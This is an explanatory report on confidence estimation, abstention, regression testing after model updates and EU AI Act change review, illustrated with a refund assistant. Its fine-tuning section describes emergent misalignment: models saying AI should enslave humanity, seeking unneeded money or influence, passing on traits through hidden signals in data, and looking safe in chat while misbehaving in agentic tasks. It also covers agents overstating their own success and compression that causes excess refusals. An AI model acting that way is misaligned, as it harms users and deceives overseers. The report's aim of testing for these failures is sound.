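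*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) shows that models also tend to state the same few confidence scores. Suppose the refund assistant states 95% for 60 of 100 requests and a lower number for the rest. The company can answer all 60 or none of them, but it can't use the scores to pick the 40 most likely to be right.

### Errors that a model repeats

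Agreement and semantic entropy rely on a model's answers varying when it lacks good grounds, but a model sometimes repeats the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such errors from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's standard answer.

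Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors, which is near chance or worse. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has almost no entropy. The other signals also deteriorated, which is more informative. On consistent errors, word probabilities reached only 0.46 to 0.63, while a classifier trained on activations from the same set of questions reached 0.75 to 0.86.

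Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a consistent error spreads the same misinformation to everyone who asks, while a varying one hides the fact that the model was guessing. If the refund assistant consistently misreads a clause, every customer with that contract gets the same wrong amount.

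Tan and colleagues improved detection of consistent errors by having a second model read the answer and training another classifier on the second model's activations. Using both classifiers raised AUROC on these errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 for familiar sets of questions. They attribute the gain to the small overlap between the models' consistent errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently got wrong.

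This does not contradict the 60% agreement on wrong options that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, which is when that model is useful as a check.

A silent fault can produce consistent errors in any model. If the search returns last year's tariff sheet, all five samples will probably use it and give the same wrong amount, and a second model that reads the same sheet may do the same. The confidence score would then be high because the calculation is easy. The date check described earlier catches this error with almost no extra work.

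### Judging a whole task

Confidence is harder to estimate for agents because the score has to cover every step. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. Another agent with the same underlying model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished code, or after being told to look for bugs in that code.

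| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.12 in either direction, so the order of the methods could be due to chance. The overestimates are too large to be due to chance. Estimates made during the work were no better. They usually fell as the agent went on, but by about the same amount whether it was succeeding or failing.

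The instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad work, and a simple statistical correction of the ordinary review produced much better calibration. The corrected score would still be of little use for deciding which work to accept, because it has an AUROC of 0.58 and assigns nearly every task a probability close to the average of 35%.

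Asking several models didn't solve the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models did not reliably favour their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code higher estimates than other models' code, but Gemini favoured GPT's, and all of them were overconfident about every model's code.

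*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate with all three methods it tested. It describes the scores as useful for ranking, whereas the results on programming tasks were less encouraging. Ranking may work better for refunds than for programming tasks because a refund takes four steps and software can partly check its outcome, but the company has to test this on its own cases.

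Signals from inside the model look more promising. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used activations from three small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) to predict success on command-line, database and Python tasks. Their predictions outperformed those of methods that use only the output. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead combined confidence signals from every step, including how they changed over the course of the task, and trained a simple program to convert them into one probability. A developer can use this approach if the outcomes of past tasks are known.

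### Questions without enough information

A customer with two contracts asks how much she will be refunded for last month. No amount is correct until she says which contract she means, so the assistant should notice this and ask her, rather than score its confidence in an answer such as "40 euros".

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some contain a false assumption, and others omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when its medicine is dosed per kilogram. The main measure is the share of such questions on which the model refrains from a definite answer. Asking for clarification or giving a clear caveat also counts. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical cases with missing details, and larger Llama models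 did hardly any better than small ones. A small language model graded the replies and matched human judgement in 88% of a sample, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

The best-known finding, from Kirichenko and colleagues, is that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two open models they could compare with versions from before that training. They also varied how long models could reason. More reasoning raised the two open models' accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often referred to the missing fact, but the final answer then included a made-up version of it.

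Newer tests also found that models often fail to abstain when they should, but they point to a different cause. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that the open and closed models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. They then trained two open reasoning models on such questions, and one of them, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, improved from 21% to 64%. So reasoning need not prevent abstention. The models probably abstained so rarely because their earlier training rewarded only definite answers. Outsiders can't check this for most closed models, since their makers do not release the versions from before reasoning training.

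Even after this training, the Qwen model noted the missing information in 78% of cases but abstained in only 64%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had found a similar gap between what reasoning models register internally and what they answer. Gu and colleagues nearly closed the gap by making the model decide whether a question is answerable before it starts to solve it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a related approach, prompting the model to stop reasoning as soon as it finds that information is missing.

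The training by Gu and colleagues has a drawback for low-confidence cases. For answerable questions, their task score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an abstention. A model can therefore learn to abstain when a fact is missing but still guess when it has weak grounds for an answer.

A company that rents its model can use the system prompt to describe when the model should not answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this, abstention increased without many more unnecessary refusals. The refund assistant's prompt could list its own cases, such as two contracts, no meter reading or an unclear month. Ordinary software can check for the first two before the question reaches the model.

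### How many requests the assistant can still answer

A company can't tell from AUROC alone how much work its assistant can take on at a tolerated error rate. The conversion below assumes that 80% of answers are correct and that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Real scores are less regular, so the figures are only a guide.

| AUROC | Coverage if 10% of the given answers may be wrong | Coverage if 5% may be wrong |
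|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4% | Almost none |
| 0.7 | 42% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 68% |

At a 5% limit, a result of 0.8 means almost five times as many answered requests as a result of 0.7. The results for programming agents are so close to 0.5 that practically no requests would be answered at either limit.

Experiments show a similar loss. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a model answering questions about videos had 88% coverage with an 18% error rate. Cutting the error rate to 9% reduced coverage to 64%. When the model saw only a third as many frames from each video, coverage at the same error rate was 54%. In the *Nature* experiment described earlier, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's coverage from 93% to 56%, and a quarter of the remaining answers were wrong.

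These figures apply to the questions the researchers tested, and on other requests a threshold can let too many errors through. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a 10% error limit for three small models. After a mild change in the mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds by topic and difficulty prevented this for two of the models on a set of science questions, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, some models with separate thresholds answered no questions.

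Setting separate thresholds also requires enough checked answers in each group. Even if every sampled answer to a storm damage request is correct, the company must check at least 29 to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate for these requests is below 10%.

A threshold can also become far too strict when the data changes. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) set thresholds for models that classify network attacks, then applied the same thresholds to traffic from another source. Two of the models still classified 77% to 78% of cases correctly, but none of their correct answers reached the threshold. The models had been almost certain of every answer on the original data, so their thresholds were close to certainty. A company that monitored only errors would see none and could miss that every request was going to employees.

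Thresholds sometimes carry over to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on one collection of long factual answers and applied them to another, and the error rates stayed broadly near the targets. Both collections test factual claims in long texts, which may explain the better result. The company can't know in advance whether its thresholds will carry over, so it needs checked answers from its own customers.

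A good ranking does not protect against this problem. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), several scores ranked errors almost equally well, but on one small model, using the probability of the top choice as the score broke a 10% limit three times as often as using a score from a trained estimator. *SHIFT-JEV* also describes a warning sign that takes little effort to check. When the researchers changed how common each correct decision was, detectors that monitored confidence missed the change, but a statistical test on the counts of the model's decisions detected 95% to 99% of the changes. The refund assistant's logs allow the same test. If the assistant normally applies the old tariff to 30% of customers and this week applies it to 60%, somebody should look at the cases, even if the confidence scores are high.

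### What customers do with expressed doubt

None of these experiments measured what people do when an assistant expresses doubt. Michael and colleagues argue that poor calibration could lead users to trust wrong answers or reject correct ones, but they tested only models. A better score helps the company decide what to refer, regardless of how customers interpret hedged answers. However, the lower cost assumed earlier for a hedged answer depends on that interpretation.

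The company can test this by showing people "Your refund is 40 euros", "Your refund is probably 40 euros" and "This is an estimate, so please wait for your bill". It should count how many would act on the amount, separately for correct and wrong answers. A wording that makes people hesitate equally over both also discourages them from relying on correct answers. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who wait, the test needs about 400 people for each wording. If only one live answer in ten is wrong, collecting 400 wrong answers would take 4,000 customers per wording, so prepared examples and volunteers are more practical.

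Until the company has such results, it should avoid showing customers the model's own confidence score. A customer can't know that a stated 73% may correspond to a success rate of 35%, as it did for the programming agent.

### Options without word probabilities

Some closed models don't provide word probabilities. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) had to test GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without them. The developer can still use stated confidence, agreement, the simpler version of semantic entropy and a second model as judge. For short answers, the results of Del and colleagues favour two runs with stated confidence, combined into one score. If the provider shows the model's reasoning, the developer can also use signals from that text.

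Another option is to run an open model over the closed model's answer and use the open model's word probabilities or activations. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the uncertainty of the model that reads the text, not of the one that wrote it. This can help detect consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues judged a small Qwen model's answers using only the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.83 using the Qwen model's own activations. They didn't test answers from a large closed model, whose remaining errors may be harder for an open model to recognise.

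For the refund assistant, the easiest first step is to have the model calculate each refund twice before any payment and state its confidence each time. A clerk then checks a few hundred of the results, including some with high scores, because errors the model repeats with high confidence would otherwise go unnoticed. If the wrong refunds score no lower than the correct ones, the company should drop the score and refer requests by type, for example every refund that involves a change of contract.

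## Experiments on how updates change an assistant's behaviour

A company tests its confidence threshold, payment guard and fallback on one version of its assistant. Any later change to the model or the software around it can make those results outdated, and some changes happen without the company's involvement. The table lists nine kinds of change, with examples from the refund assistant.

| Change | Who usually makes it | Example |
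|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider | A newer model no longer asks which of two contracts a customer means |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | Either | The company trains the model on its best customer chats |
| System prompt | Company | An employee adds "keep replies short" |
| Sampling settings, including the amount of reasoning | Company, though a provider can change the defaults | The company switches off reasoning to save money |
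| Numerical precision | Provider, or the company if it runs the model itself | The provider stores each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 |
| Retrieval data | Company | A draft tariff sheet enters the search index |
| Tools | Company or the tool's supplier | The billing system starts to return amounts in cents |
| Safety filters | Either | A stricter filter blocks the word "shock" |
| Hosting software | Provider | Requests move to a different type of chip |

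### Changes that the provider makes

A provider may offer the same model under both an alias and a dated snapshot name. An alias such as "gpt-5" points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while a snapshot name should always point to the same version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and two publish a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. Since May 2024, DeepSeek has used the same alias for several successive model versions.

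Even when a customer pins a model snapshot, the provider can still change its filters or request routing. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one described in its safety report. They scored only disclosure, so their results do not show how often providers make changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in models at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer them. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly because of other requests the server handles at the same moment, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range.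 They found 37 such shifts, a little under one per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open models, whose users might expect more stability.

No provider confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. A shift in the probabilities doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. But the check costs an estimated 14 cents a year per endpoint, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning in tests on models the researchers altered themselves. The electricity company could use it to decide when to run a proper test, if its provider returns probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, did so.

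### The same questions a few months apart

In the best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In one task, the models judged whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with or without an instruction to think step by step. The table shows the share of correct answers.

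| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, "think step by step" | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-3.5, "think step by step" | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first draft had tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always correct. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was checking for divisors. The draft also marked code as a failure if it did not run exactly as written, which penalised the newer version for adding explanatory text around the code.

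The figures in the table come from the revised paper, in which half the numbers are composite. Always answering "prime" would score only 50% on that set, so the March version's 84% is probably due to the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas about four in five composites in this range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have identified the easy composites and guessed at the rest. Zou told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

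The change in behaviour is a problem for a company that builds on such a model, even if the model has lost no ability. An instruction that raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 percentage points in March added almost nothing in June, because the newer version did not follow it and gave one-word answers. Over the same three months, the instruction became more useful for GPT-3.5. A system prompt tuned for one version may therefore need rewriting for the next.

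In a more recent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated 14 simulated conversations, each 20 turns long, between users who appear delusional and the chat version of GPT-5, which OpenAI offers under an alias. Another team's run in August 2025 had produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, as helpful behaviour. In the October repeat, the ratio was reversed. The sample was small and a language model did the grading, but GPT-4o behaved much the same in both months, so a difference between the teams' methods probably did not cause the reversal.

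The same researchers compared OpenAI's website with its API, the interface that other software uses to access its models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. A company therefore can't judge its assistant by testing the model on the provider's website.

### Fine-tuning and unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training material. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the same code had little effect when the examples presented it as teaching material.

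Later experiments reproduced the effect at very different rates. Dickson, whose work Kaplan also summarises, found misaligned answers in 0.68% of cases across nine open models, up from 0.07% before fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to about 41% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training on risky financial advice. The questions and training data differed, so the rates are not directly comparable.

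*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to fix the model at once, but the researchers found that the improvement was largely due to the length of the example answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies across questions and that the original model's activations partly predict where it will occur. So the effect is real, but nobody can yet predict its size for a particular set of training examples.

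In his own experiment, Kaplan separated the effect of the training's content from the effect of its amount. He fine-tuned two small open models, each time on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked the models unrelated questions to test whether they would decline money, access or influence that their task did not require. The table shows the drop in the share of good answers, in percentage points, relative to a model trained only on correct advice.

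| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (has no reasoning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model still looked unharmed when 75% of its training answers were harmful, and a clear change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the change grew steadily as the harmful share rose. An electricity company that tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore trigger behaviour that its tests missed. Kaplan studied small models with deliberately bad training data, so a normal update may change behaviour far less.

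Harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), two small models became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, though training on harmful material had a larger effect. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same in models that process speech, which still detected harmful requests internally but refused fewer of them. Inspecting the training examples may not rule out a problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model became misaligned after training on number sequences written by another misaligned model, even though suspicious sequences had been removed.

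If the electricity company fine-tunes its model on polite customer chats, it should then check, with a test copy of the payment tool connected, that the assistant still turns down a caller who claims to be a manager and demands a refund. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks that involved taking actions.

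### Lower numerical precision

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing the billions of numbers that make it up less precisely. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, but a company that checked only text quality would have missed this because quality stayed within two points of the original or improved.

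Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations that used two popular 4-bit methods. At the mildest levels, which keep about five bits or more per number, the refusal rate changed by less than three points. The effect also depended on the model, with the same 4-bit method lowering the refusal rate by 68 points in one small Llama model and by 12 points in a Mistral model.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that quantization leaves intact the internal pattern a model uses to represent refusal, but pruning, which removes some of the model's numbers, shifts it. Kadadekar also found the pattern almost unchanged, even in the models that had largely stopped refusing. An intact pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses, so the company has to test refusals directly.

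*Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that more compression sometimes makes a model refuse more rather than less, which could block genuine emergency reports. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that compression to 3-bit precision also led a model to give biased answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items it had previously answered without bias. Standard quality measures did not detect the change.

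Some systems compress the input instead of the model, turning long documents into a compact internal form before the model processes them. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this also lowers refusal rates. So the company could weaken its assistant's safety by making document search cheaper, even without changing the model.

### Small edits to the prompt

One sentence can change an assistant's behaviour as much as a new model can, as the "I abstain" line did in Moon's tests. Dickson found that the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers twice as often when asked to reply in a structured data format. Developers often request such formats so that other software can process the reply, and few would think of this as a safety matter.

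Prompt edits and model updates also interact, as the prime-number results show. If the electricity company changes both on the same day and wrong refunds increase, it can't tell which change was responsible. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide for companies, rates changing both at once as the riskiest kind of update and advises testing the two changes separately before testing them together. This requires running the same test set four times, once for each combination of old or new model and old or new prompt.

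### Regressions behind an unchanged average

Suppose the company runs 1,000 test requests on the old and the new version of its assistant, and each gets 950 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 910 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

The score is 95% before and after the update, yet 40 requests that used to work now fail. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these failures negative flips and their share of all requests the negative flip rate, which is 4% here. Whether they matter depends on which requests fail. If the 40 newly solved requests are statements about refunds and the 40 newly failed ones are payments to the wrong account, the update would save 800 euros and lose 8,000, based on the earlier cost estimates of 20 and 200 euros per error.

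*MUSCLE* (2024) counted negative flips after updates to several open models and found rates as high as 60% or more. Flips were especially common in summarising, where any small drop in a summary's score can count as one. The rate was higher when the new model was only slightly better on average, so a small change in average performance doesn't mean that little has changed.

In a paired test, both versions handle the same requests, and the company examines those on which their results differ. Suppose that, of 1,000 requests, 40 newly fail and 20 are newly solved, lowering the score from 95% to 93%. If each of the 60 differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. If the company had instead tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 requests and got the same scores, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about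 6% of the time. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the hundreds of requests that both versions solve.

Some flips are normal variation between runs. Kaplan points out that in the study of ChatGPT, the same version's answers differed between runs in 2.8% of cases in one measurement and 7.0% in another. At the higher rate, most of the 80 differences in the table above could be noise. The company should therefore run the old version twice to count the flips that occur without an update, then repeat each newly failed request several times on both versions.

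The company can compare far more requests if it doesn't need to know the correct answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from a referral to a payment. The company could compute this overnight from thousands of past requests and have an employee read the cases that changed. But the measure misses a change from an offer of 40 euros to one of 140, because both outcomes are of the same type, so the company still needs test requests with known results.

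### How many test requests a comparison needs

A fall from 95% to 93% means 40% more errors, but detecting it takes a large test. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power), with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version gets its own set of requests, the number needed per version is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

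where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.95 and 0.93, the result is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 requests per version. Detecting a fall to 94% would take about 8,100.

In a paired test, the expression in square brackets becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of requests on which the two versions differ. The test can use fewer requests when the versions differ less often.

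| Newly failed | Newly solved | Requests needed, each run on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 6.65% | 4.65% | about 2,200 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,200 |
| 3% | 1% | about 800 |
| 2% | 0% | about 400 |

In the first row, the two versions' errors are independent. Pairing then makes the test no more sensitive, but the company has to write only 2,200 requests instead of 4,400. Successive versions of a model usually share many errors, so one of the lower rows is more likely to apply. The company can estimate d from a first run with a few hundred requests.

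Kaplan treats each group of paraphrases as a single unit because six wordings of the same question, like repeated runs of one task, do not count as six requests. He also found that most of the uncertainty in his comparisons came from the models' own variation and only 2% to 16% from the automatic grader. A company in a similar position would gain more from spending on additional questions than on better grading.

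These calculations suit frequent, minor errors. For emergency reports, the company might have only 50 test messages, far too few to detect a two-point fall, so an employee should read every reply that newly fails. Testing many categories separately also increases the number of false alarms. With 20 categories and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, every update would produce one false alarm on average.

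### Staged release and live traffic

Test requests never cover everything that customers write, so companies also compare versions on live traffic. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes starting with a gate, an automatic check that blocks an update if it falls short of fixed standards for safety and performance. After that, the electricity company could proceed in steps:

1. The new version processes copies of real requests. Customers see only the old version's replies, and the new one can't make payments.
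2. The new version serves a randomly chosen 1% of customers, then 10%, then half, while staff compare errors, referrals and complaints between the two groups.
3. The old version stays available for some weeks, so that the company can switch back.

The first step cannot harm anyone, but it tests only part of a conversation. If the new version asks for the date of a contract, the customer never sees the question and so cannot reply. The test also does not reveal faults in the payment tool.

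The second step limits how many customers a bad update affects, but it also limits what the company can learn. With 1,000 requests a day and 1% of them on the new version, detecting a fall in the share of correct answers from 95% to 93% would take more than four months. At 10%, it would take two weeks. Both estimates assume that the company knows immediately which answers are wrong. An error that affects one request in 1,000 has only an even chance of occurring during a week at 10%. Customers who are overpaid may never complain, and the company can learn little from a June release about how the new version will perform on the night of a winter storm.

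A staged release also requires the company to control when the model changes. If the provider alters the model behind an alias, every customer gets the new version at once, leaving no group on the old version to compare against. The company can then only compare this week's results with last week's, when the weather and the requests may have been different. It therefore has a strong reason to pin a snapshot where the provider offers one, and to repeat a fixed set of test requests every day.

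### Does a bigger change have a bigger effect?

Many review triggers assume that the size of a modification indicates how much behaviour will change. Some rules, for example, measure size by the amount of computation spent on training. Kaplan's experiment is direct evidence against relying on that measure alone. Every model in a series received the same amount of fine-tuning on the same questions, and only the content of the answers differed, yet the change in behaviour ranged from nothing to 43 percentage points.

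How much a model's weights change is a poor guide to how much it will forget. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested several measures of change as predictors of forgetting when a model learns a new task. Some models changed a great deal without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The shift in the model's word probabilities on examples of the new task predicted forgetting far better.

Even that relationship is unreliable outside the original experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between this shift and the loss of other skills. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a positive correlation on one set of training data and a mostly negative one on another, where a larger shift often went with less forgetting. Each of those correlations rests on only six models, too few to settle the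 question. All three studies measured the loss of skills such as mathematics and following instructions, which may not predict whether a model still refuses a harmful request.

A company also has to run the new version to measure a shift in its outputs, so it could just as well run its own test requests then. For the refund assistant, it makes more sense to base the triggers on the kind of change and the test results. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar combination for providers, with separate triggers for new capabilities, measured drift in behaviour and changes to particular components. The electricity company could run a few hundred paired requests after every edit, however small, and start a full review if a payment or emergency request newly fails. A new model version, a new tool or a higher refund limit would require a full review whatever the short test found.

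## What laws and company policies count as a change that needs review

The electricity company can write its own review triggers, but legislators and AI companies have already written some. Under European product law, a change counts if the product no longer matches the one that passed its assessment. AI companies' safety policies deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so most of their triggers concern changes that make a model much more dangerous. Neither set of rules has much to do with wrong refunds, but a company can adapt triggers from both.

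### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the EU market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose that was assessed.

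*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the law treats a substantially modified system as a new one that needs its own conformity assessment. If another company made the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect, which may reduce the work.

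In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Later its personnel department also uses the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification, since promotion is a separate high-risk use and the new data and video analysis may bring new risks. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

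- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the results between demographic groups.
- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

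When the retailer lowers the score, different people reach the shortlist even though the code and training data stay the same. For a company that rents its model, the vendor's model swap matters most. Whether it counts depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update, so the legal treatment of a change can depend on documents written years earlier, before the launch.

The Commission has promised guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, but in June Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. The Commission's drafts of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). In the meantime, Schnurr points to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a similar definition. In its draft guidance on that law, the Commission asks whether an update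 creates or increases risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for example by giving attackers a new way in, and gives examples of updates that do and do not qualify. Schnurr recommends using the method but not the thresholds, because the AI Act covers much more than security.

He also suggests that the guidelines sort changes into four layers: the model, the system around it (such as tools, data and prompts), the safeguards, and the organisation. Developers can easily overlook changes to the organisation. If the electricity company stops having a clerk check 20 refunds a day, a silent fault may go unnoticed for months, even though the software hasn't changed.

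Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count. Lists would make the law more predictable, especially for small companies without lawyers. However, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that published his paper, and any firm that constantly updates its software would benefit from a long list of exempt changes.

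### Changes assessed in advance

A substantial modification is one that the provider did not foresee or plan, so a provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning while in use is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and recorded it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

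The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea furthest. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA expects a plan to have three parts, and the table shows how the electricity company could fill them in for a new model version.

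| Part of the plan | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | Replace the model with a newer dated snapshot from the same provider, with the same tools and the same refund limit |
| Protocol for making and testing it | Run 1,200 past requests on both versions; reject the new one if it gets significantly more of them wrong, or if any payment or emergency request newly fails |
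| Assessment of its impact | The new version may ask fewer questions before it pays; the payment guard limits losses to 200 euros per refund and 6,000 euros per day; the old snapshot stays available |

With such a plan, the company sets the pass mark before it sees the results and before a sales manager has promised customers the new version. The plan also saves time, because the engineers don't need new approval for a routine update.

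A plan that allowed "any improvement to the model" would exempt nearly every change from review. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly they define the first assessment. A device manufacturer has to convince the FDA that its plan is narrow enough, but the AI Act lets many providers assess their own systems.

A good plan for one product can also leave out the effects on another. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk of dying within 30 days of an operation, and an alarm system on the ward uses that estimate to set its sensitivity. An update within the approved plan then makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm's vendor validated it with the old estimates, so the alarm may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. The electricity company faces the same risk whenever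 the supplier of its billing system makes an update that looks harmless.

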